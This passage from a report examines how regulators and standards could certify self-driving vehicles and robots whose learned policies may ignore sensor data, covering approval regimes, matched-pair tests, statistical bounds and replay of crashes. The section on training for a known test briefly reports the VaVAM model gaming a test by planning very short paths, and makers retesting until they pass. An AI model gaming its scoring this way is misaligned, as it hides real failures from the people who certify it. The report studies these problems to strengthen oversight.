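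Software updates can bring back a failure to act on sensor data. A UN paper on AI in vehicles treats a retrained network as a new version that needs fresh validation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That validation can miss the failure if the manufacturer repeats the wrong tests. As ReCogDrive was trained further, its NAVSIM score rose but its reaction to a stopped car weakened, so a manufacturer relying on that score would have considered the weaker model an improvement.

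### Approval in the European Union

The EU has its own binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. A 2026 amendment widened their scope and brought their definitions closer to the UN framework, according to the Commission's text. Authorities review the manufacturer's evidence and can test the vehicle before approving it. If they choose tests in which the car's recent motion and the road ahead call for different actions, they may find before sale that the car is not using a sensor's data.

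The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for AI in vehicles to vehicle law, but lawmakers must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write future vehicle rules.

### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves a car before sale. No federal safety standard sets overall driving requirements for automated systems. Federal law requires safety standards to be objective, so the Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that phrases such as "competent and careful" could not simply become US standards.

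One existing standard, FMVSS 127, comes close to testing whether a car acts on its sensor data. As issued by NHTSA in 2024, it requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks by September 2029. A car must avoid hitting a stopped test vehicle, and it must not brake hard when it drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars. Together, these tests show whether braking depends on an obstacle being in the way. But emergency braking may use its own sensor and software, so a car could pass even if its learned driving policy didn't respond to obstacles. In that case, emergency braking would protect against some of the policy's failures.

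If NHTSA finds a safety defect in vehicles already sold, the manufacturer must recall them. US law covers defects in performance as well as in parts and materials, so the agency would not have to prove that a camera or computer had malfunctioned. It could argue that cars which repeatedly drive into visible vehicles pose an unreasonable risk. But it first needs evidence from the road, which can take a long time to gather, as the Tesla investigation shows.

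Companies must report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In 2026, NHTSA sought to renew this requirement for three years in a streamlined form. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include whether a system failed and how far the vehicles drove with automation on. Even with those additions, a company could correctly report that no system failed in a crash that happened because the vehicle didn't act on what a sensor reported.

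Most other federal activity on automated driving is voluntary or unfinished. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) discussed functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, as one way to reduce risk during development. NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024) proposed a voluntary oversight programme. In July 2026, the agency began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing. The comment period runs until July 2027.

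Consumer Reports warns that if the United States adopted safety cases without independent review, they could become a paperwork exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. The carmakers' alliance argues, in response to similar proposals, that outside review would still depend on the reviewer's judgement. Both concerns apply when a system disregards a sensor. The manufacturer may not notice that its safety case fails to show that the system acts on the sensor's reports, and an outside reviewer without access to the model may be unable to check whether it does.

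### China's mandatory standard

China published its first mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. At Level 3, the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over when it can't continue, while at Level 4 the car must handle those situations without help. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

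China uses type approval, so its authorities examine vehicles before sale. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) describes China's spring 2026 proposals as detailed but mostly qualitative, and says they often use words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient". The proposals included requirements for claims, arguments and evidence, as in a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules draw on the draft global regulation but add more detailed provisions.

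The final standard specifies what a car must do when it can no longer drive safely. A Level 3 car whose driver fails to take over must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it must at least aim to stop in its lane. These requirements cover failures that the car detects, but a driving policy that ignores its camera gives no sign that a safe stop is needed.

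On 10 November 2026, a Chinese national standards committee published six draft guidance documents on AI in vehicles, including one on testing end-to-end driving systems, the kind in which this problem arises. Comments close on 10 December. The guidance would not be mandatory, but a method for testing end-to-end systems could give approval authorities something specific to ask for.

Crash investigators in China will have better access to vehicle records. A mandatory standard already covers data recording in automated vehicles. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court said that courts may order manufacturers and operators to hand over true and complete records when a court needs them to establish the cause of a crash.

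### Robots with a separate safety system

For safety, makers of industrial robots usually rely on a separate system rather than a learned policy. This system is an independent protective channel of the kind described earlier.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation in a workplace, including the gripper and the objects the robot handles. The standard lists safety functions, such as an emergency stop and limits on speed and position, and requires each to be reliable enough for the risk it controls. It doesn't cover robots for the home, so a kitchen arm would need to follow other standards.

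ISO 13849 rates that reliability in performance levels from a to e. Industrial robots commonly need level d for important safety functions, which means that each function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. For a robot that works 6,000 hours a year, that is less than once in about 167 years. Designers reach this level with reliable parts, duplicate circuits and checks that detect faults. IEC 61508, a general standard on which many others are based, uses four safety integrity levels and also covers how engineers develop the software.

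If a scanner stops an arm whenever a person comes within a metre, the performance level covers the scanner, the safety controller and the circuit that stops the motors, but not the policy that controls the arm. If the policy fails to respond to its camera data and moves the arm towards someone, the scanner still stops it. The standards therefore limit the harm, but they do not reveal that the policy failed to respond to the camera data.

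This works well when a simple sensor can measure the danger. But an arm that carries an empty gripper to a shelf passes all of these checks, because no person is near and the arm hasn't broken a speed limit. That may be only a nuisance if the arm should be carrying a cup, but if it is supposed to hold the cap on a bottle of acid, the missing cap is itself the hazard, and a scanner designed to detect people can't detect that. ISO 10218 requires a risk assessment of the whole application, so the installer should consider this case and might add a gripper sensor. But the assessment depends on the installer realising that the policy might continue after its camera shows that the cap has gone.

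Putting the learned policy inside the safety function would be harder to justify. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above. Failure rates for relays and circuits come from long experience with many identical parts. A neural network has no comparable rate, because it can pass every test and then fail each time a particular situation arises.

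ISO and IEC standards are voluntary for robots too, though customers, insurers and regulators often expect compliance. The US has no federal workplace standard specifically for robots. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from serious recognised hazards, and inspectors can refer to industry standards when judging whether an employer has met that duty.

### EU law on machinery and AI

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It is binding and covers most robots sold as machines. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks, including those from its autonomous behaviour, and design its control system so that faults do not create dangerous situations. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.

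A manufacturer can usually assess its own machine, but an outside body must take part when a safety function depends on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers and regulators could dispute whether this wording covers a network that stops learning before sale. If a conventional scanner protects people and the learned policy only chooses movements, the policy does not trigger the outside assessment. This encourages manufacturers to keep safety functions separate from the learned policy, which makes robots safer, but it also means that nobody outside the company has to examine whether the policy uses its camera.

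The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must keep the data available to authorities for a year. For a scanner, the record might show when a person came too close and when the arm stopped, but it doesn't have to show why the policy was moving the arm towards that person.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need outside assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check that their data are suitable, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

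A policy that ignores its camera can still score well on accuracy and robustness, so these are not good tests of whether it acts on what its sensors report. To expose the fault, a developer would have to read the duty to manage risks as requiring a test of what the policy does when the relevant fact in the image changes.

### Robots that fall when they stop

A separate safety system works best when stopping the machine makes it safe. Standards for electrical equipment distinguish three ways to stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on. Emergency stops must be category 0 or 1.

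An arm bolted to the floor can have brakes that hold its joints when the power is cut. A two-legged robot may fall over, and a 70 kg machine can badly injure someone beside it. With a category 1 stop, it could kneel or sit down before the power is cut, but it would have to keep its balance for those few seconds. If a learned policy does the balancing, the safe stop depends on that policy and on the sensors that measure the robot's tilt and the forces on its feet.

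Ignoring a sensor then becomes a fault in the safety function itself. Suppose the robot's policy learned to kneel on level floors and gives too little weight to the tilt sensor. The robot may kneel correctly in every indoor test but fall when someone presses the emergency stop on a ramp. A performance level for the stop button and its wiring would not reveal this fault, because both would work.

ISO has begun a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, including legged and two-wheeled ones. It was at the working-draft stage in 2025. Manufacturers cannot certify against a draft, so makers of walking robots have had to combine existing standards with their own risk assessments. Many keep people out of the robot's work area, which protects them if the robot falls, whether or not its policy uses its sensors.

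## What could certification and oversight require?

The standard for walking robots is still a draft, and the UN group revising the driving rules has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, so both the standard and the rules could still require direct evidence that a machine acts on what its sensors report. The experiments and crash investigations point to six requirements. Parts of some already exist as rules or proposals, and the rest are inferences from the evidence.

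| Requirement | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| A declared list of which sensor must govern which safety-relevant action | Inferred, though recent safety-case proposals come close |
| Matched-pair tests with pass limits | Inferred from research. UN assessors may run such tests but don't have to |
| Sensor-fault tests scored on physical harm as well as task success | Researchers have used such scores. Making them a requirement is an inference |
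| Time limits for detecting a fault and responding | Normal practice for car electronics. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its times but has set no limits |
| Repeat tests after every model update | Proposed in general terms for self-driving vehicles. Repeating matched pairs is an inference |
| Stored inputs and model versions for replaying a decision | The UN rules cover stored images. Full replay is an inference |

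### Declaring which sensor governs which action

For each safety-relevant action, the maker would declare which fact should change the action, which sensor supplies that fact, and how large and fast the change must be. An entry for the arm with the cup might read: "If the cup leaves the gripper, the arm stops moving towards the shelf within half a second, using either the wrist camera or the measured gripper opening." The entry would also state what the arm may do if the wrist camera fails, so testers don't count sensible reliance on body readings as a fault.

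The maker would choose the sensors. Sidley notes that the UN's global regulation mandates no particular technology, and a declared list wouldn't either. If a car uses lidar to brake for obstacles, its maker could declare the lidar, and the car's camera would then not have to affect braking.

Such a list could be added to two recent proposals for safety cases. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) analyses SimLingo, a VLA model that drives in simulation using only a camera. The first function it lists for SimLingo is processing camera information properly, and it makes this a goal of the safety case. But its two argument templates cover only whether the car accepts safe instructions from its user and rejects dangerous ones. The camera goal is also so vague that high detection accuracy alone might seem to meet it.

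The other proposal, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), comes from the University of Warwick and Wayve, a company whose driving system is a single network trained end to end. It divides the safety case into 15 stages, from gathering requirements to updating cars on the road. The paper works through three parts for Wayve's system: requirements and data, the qualifications of the testing staff, and methods for monitoring cars after release. A developer could complete all three without finding out whether the camera affects braking.

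That question does fit into their framework, in which developers write down "defeaters", objections that they must either answer or accept as a remaining risk. One defeater could be that the car detects a stopped vehicle but plans as if the lane were clear. A matched-pair test would answer that objection.

### Scoring harm and limiting response time

If a failed camera prevents a robot from finishing its task, a certification test should count a safe stop as a pass. The test must also score physical harm. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, the robot arm usually failed its task whether the wrist camera's image was frozen or black, but the frozen image led to far more dangerous movements.

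A rule could use the experimenters' definitions of harm. For example, they counted a drop when the arm lost an established grasp and the object then fell more than 5 cm within a tenth of a second. Regulators would still have to decide how much of each harm to allow. An arm that works beside people needs a lower force limit than one behind a fence.

A time limit has to depend on the machine's speed and the range of its sensors. Suppose the delivery vehicle's camera freezes just before an obstacle comes into view 15 m ahead, and the vehicle must stop 2 m short of it, which leaves 13 m. At 5 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² takes 4.2 m, so the vehicle has 8.8 m, or about 1.8 seconds, to detect the fault and start braking. At 10 m/s, braking alone takes 16.7 m, so no detector would be fast enough, and the vehicle would have to drive more slowly or use a longer-range sensor.

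### An acceptance test for a delivery vehicle

Suppose the maker of the delivery vehicle declares that its front camera governs braking for stationary objects in daylight. The vehicle travels at 5 m/s and plans four seconds ahead. A tester draws 300 sites at random from its routes and rebuilds them in a simulator. At each site, the tester places a randomly chosen object at a random distance between 8 and 18 m. The vehicle plans a path in four versions of the scene. These are invented results and limits for one site.

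| Scene | Planned distance | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear lane | 20.0 m | At least 18 m |
| Clear lane, repeated with new random numbers | 19.8 m | Within 0.5 m of the first plan |
| Stopped car 12 m ahead | 9.6 m | At most 10 m |
| Same car parked beside the lane | 19.4 m | At least 18 m |

The vehicle passes at a site only if it meets all four limits. A vehicle that always drives very slowly would fail the clear-lane test, and one that brakes at any sign of an added object would fail the parked-car test. The vehicle in the earlier example would fail the stopped-car test because it shortened its average plan only from 20 to 18 m for a car 12 m ahead.

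The simulator also needs a check. After the maker submits its results, the tester could pick 30 of the sites at random and repeat the runs there with a real vehicle and soft dummies. If the real vehicle stopped much later than the simulated one, the simulated results wouldn't count.

### What 300 clean trials prove

If a vehicle fails at a share p of sites, the chance that it passes at 300 independently chosen sites is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

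p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1 percent

After trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Gao and colleagues give exact bounds of 13.9 percent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 percent after 50. If the rule allowed one failure, the tester would need 473 trials for a 1 percent bound.

A 1 percent failure rate is high for braking. At that rate, a fleet that meets 1,000 stopped objects a day could fail to respond properly to ten of them. A tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

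A tester could also reach 300 trials by using only six sites and running 50 variations at each, changing the colour of the stopped car or moving it slightly. But if a vehicle fails at one site in five because of something about the site, such as a shadow across the lane, there is a 26 percent chance (0.8⁶) that none of the six sites has the problem and the vehicle passes all 300 trials.

The loss depends on how similar the results at one site are, measured by a correlation ρ that is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. With 50 variations per site, 300 trials give about as much information as 300 / (1 + 49ρ) independent ones.

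| Correlation within a site | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 51 | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 22% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

If no trial fails, the tester can't estimate this correlation, because every trial has the same outcome. The cautious choice is to count sites rather than trials. Cercola and colleagues faced the same problem with 144 obstacle scenes built at six sites. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole sites and repeated the test at six new ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to robot hands, judging claims about unfamiliar objects by the number of objects tested rather than the number of attempts.

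Even 300 independent test sites support a claim only about the conditions they came from. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) states that such bounds assume every trial is an independent draw from one specified distribution. Suppose the tester sampled only daylight, but a tenth of the vehicle's real encounters with obstacles happen at dusk. A vehicle that passed every test could still fail in 1 percent of daylight encounters and all dusk encounters, for an overall failure rate of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9 percent.

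*ROBOGATE* (2026) proposes a test for robot policies before they go into use, with fixed pass thresholds and extra trials near the conditions where a policy starts to fail. This is a good way to discover the problem at dusk. But because the extra trials focus on hard cases, the failure count does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. Certification would need both a search for weaknesses and a separate random sample of ordinary conditions.

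No UN rule sets a number like 300. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in April 2026 that the guidance on testing a car's fallback response should no longer mention statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Manufacturers would instead explain why they chose their scenarios and how many they ran.

### Retesting after an update

Chen and colleagues say that after changing a system already on the road, a developer should assess the effect of the change, repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has got worse, validate the system again and update the safety case. NHTSA asked Tesla how it defines "regressions", a term in the company's internal documents on system performance, and requested comparisons between software versions.

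The Netherlands has proposed a lighter approach for the UN rules. Carmakers would run an AI management system, meaning company procedures for data, training, validation, changes and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal would avoid product-specific AI tests and new approvals for model updates. Carmakers could then release safety fixes quickly. But ReCogDrive's reaction to a stopped car weakened during training while its benchmark score rose. Company procedures would catch such a change only if they tested that reaction.

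As a compromise, the maker could rerun its matched pairs after every update and seek a new approval only if a declared response had weakened by more than a set amount. This can take far fewer trials than comparing success rates. Gao and colleagues calculate that an 80 percent chance of telling a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 trials per policy. Suppose a tester instead measures how much two versions of the delivery vehicle's software shorten their plans for the same obstacles. If the difference between versions has a standard deviation of 2 m across sites, testing at about 34 sites would give the same chance of detecting an average weakening of 1 m.

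Other changes besides retraining also call for a retest. Gao and colleagues point out that a new control rate or a different length of observation history changes the system under test. A new camera could also change it.

### Replaying a decision

To replay a crash with the pedestrian erased, an investigator needs the original inputs and the model version. The network's decision may also have depended on state kept from earlier inputs or on random numbers, so the vehicle has to store those too. Before altering an input, the investigator replays the decision with nothing changed and checks that it produces the recorded action.

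Storage is manageable if the vehicle keeps full data only around an event. Suppose a network receives four uncompressed colour images of 1920 × 1080 pixels ten times a second. That is about 250 megabytes a second, or 3.5 gigabytes for the 14 seconds in the UN drafters' proposal. An ordinary memory card could hold several such recordings.

The global regulation requires data to be in standard formats and the manufacturer to explain how to interpret them, according to Sidley. Under guidance proposed by SAE, an engineering society, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause of any collision an automated car has in the manufacturer's road tests or an assessor's tests. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the causes, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Replay would let an assessor check that explanation. For robots, *Safety in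 Embodied AI* (2026) calls for guidelines on logging and on analysis after incidents.

### Outcomes alone, or also how the action was produced?

Some of these requirements cover why a machine acted as it did, as well as what it did. The main dispute is whether regulators should ask why.

People who favour judging outcomes alone can argue that a car that fails to stop does the same damage whatever information its network was using, and that examiners license human drivers by watching them drive. Outcome rules also leave makers free to change their designs, while a rule written around today's networks could soon be out of date. Researchers' measures of what happens inside a network, such as attention maps and probes, are still unreliable.

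They can also point to protection that works regardless of why the policy chose its action. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard placed between a driving network and the car's controls. Its five rules each limit throttle, brake or steering, for example to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. If the network detects a stopped car but doesn't brake, such a guard could brake for it. But the guard relies on the network's own signals about the scene, so it could also miss an obstacle that the network misses. A guard with its own sensor would avoid this.

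The best argument for requiring more is that serious outcomes are too rare to measure in time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system causes fewer than one death per 100 million kilometres, it would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without a death, and a major update could make much of that record irrelevant. A fault that appears only when a car approaches a stopped vehicle at speed could stay hidden until it causes a fatal crash.

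The usual substitutes for crash data are not enough to certify a self-driving system. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that the public evidence on end-to-end driving systems consists mainly of benchmark results, not certificates that could support deployment. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues that standard driving metrics are also insufficient for analysing a model's reasoning. It cites a CausalDriveBench finding that models that answered causal questions more accurately did not predict paths more accurately. A regulator therefore can't infer good driving from good explanations, or the reverse.

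Supporters of outcome rules can reply, with good reason, that regulators can stage the rare situations and score what the car does. A matched-pair test largely does this, without looking inside the network. It includes the clear lane and the parked car to show that the vehicle stopped because of the obstacle. The two sides therefore disagree less about certification than they seem to.

They still differ over a car that passes every staged test even though its camera has little influence on how it drives. If lidar governs its braking, the car may be safe, and the declared list would show that it relies on lidar. If the car relies on a stored map, it may fail when something new appears in the road, and a test with unpredictable objects should reveal that.

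Evidence from inside the network is a poor criterion for certification, because a network can represent a fact without using it to control movement. The evidence is more useful for repair. If a decoder finds that the network represented an obstacle the machine failed to avoid, engineers can work on how the network turns representations into actions before they try more visual training.

### Training for a known test

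Makers will train their cars for any test they know. This is useful if it teaches a car to stop for all kinds of objects in all kinds of lanes. But the car may instead learn the particular test sites and dummies, or exploit a weakness in the scoring. For example, it could avoid every obstacle by planning very short paths, as VaVAM did in the repeated-frame test, so the acceptance test also sets a minimum distance for a clear lane.

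Regulators could publish the method and limits but draw new sites and objects for every test. Secret test items are harder to reconcile with laws that require objective standards, as U.S. law does. Publishing the sites and the program that chose them after the test would let a maker challenge the result.

A less obvious problem is that makers could repeat a test until their vehicle passes. A vehicle that fails at 1 percent of sites has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If its maker can try again with new sites and report only the best result, the chance of at least one pass reaches about 50 percent after 14 attempts. Makers should therefore have to register each attempt in advance and report them all.

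### Costs and trade secrets

The paperwork alone could be a heavy burden for a small company. Chen and colleagues calculate that a complete safety case in their framework has at least 150 parts, and they built spreadsheet templates to make it manageable. Physical tests also take time. If one run with a robot arm takes two minutes, including putting the objects back, then 300 trials of four runs each take 40 hours for a single entry on the declared list. Simulation can reduce this time, and so can stopping early when the result is clear. Gao and colleagues cite a method for comparing robot policies that saves up to 32 percent of trials by stopping early.

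Several authors propose lighter requirements for less dangerous machines. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper, contrasts a children's toy with a self-driving limousine. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) recommends tiers of compliance and warns that overly strict standards may deter development. The tiers should depend on the harm a machine can do, not on the size of its maker, because a small company's delivery vehicle can injure a pedestrian as badly as a large company's can.

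Small carmakers that buy a driving system from a supplier could also share the cost of approving it. The United Kingdom has outlined how authorities might approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, which would avoid reassessing it for each vehicle type. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK paper also lists drawbacks: companies might withhold information, and it could be unclear who is legally responsible.

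Matched-pair tests don't have to expose many trade secrets, because the network can stay on the maker's computers while the tester supplies the inputs and reads the planned movements. The tester does need proof that the vehicles run the same network. The maker could provide a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the model file and changes if anyone alters the file.

Replaying a crash requires deeper access, and regulators already have ways to handle confidential material. NHTSA lets a company submit a full version of its material for the agency and a redacted one for the public. Redaction protects secrets, but it also keeps outside researchers from checking the agency's conclusions. If Tesla doesn't fully answer the agency's questions, it could face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

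### Who should run the tests

| Who | Main advantage | Main weakness | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Knows the system and can test every update | Judges its own product | Full inputs, outputs and model files, including those from suppliers |
| Accredited laboratory | Independent of the design team, and can use the same equipment for many makers | Usually depends on makers for its fees | The declared list, a way to supply inputs and read actions, proof of the model version, and all earlier attempts |
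| Regulator | Can demand evidence and restrict or recall a product | May lack specialist staff and equipment | Test results, the right to repeat any of them, and full replay data after a serious crash |

The maker could run the whole set of tests, a laboratory could repeat a random sample and add sites of its own, and the regulator could set the limits and keep the power to demand a replay. Even a small sample would discourage false reporting. If a maker had misreported 15 of its 300 results, a laboratory that repeated 30 randomly chosen tests would have about an 80 percent chance of finding at least one false result. *Embodied AI* suggests that a new national laboratory within a government AI safety institute could verify robots' safety, or that governments could give the job to private bodies.

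Authorities seem able to get access, but it is less clear that they have the skill to use it. Under the UN's global regulation, they may require demonstrations, audits or extra tests. The new UN regulation for type approval contains a provision on the competence of authorities. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the United Kingdom explained that this provision applies only to authorities that grant approvals, so an authority that accepts another country's approval doesn't have to meet it.

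The UN's draft guidance lists ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for the competence and impartiality of testing laboratories, as relevant, but according to GlobalAutoRegs the guidance does not require anyone to hold that accreditation. A UN workshop on implementing the new rules first met on 15 October 2026. The TÜV Association, which represents testing organisations, and OICA, the international carmakers' association, share its secretariat. The workshop can recommend changes to the rules and could draw up a common matched-pair test, so that authorities would not each have to develop their own.
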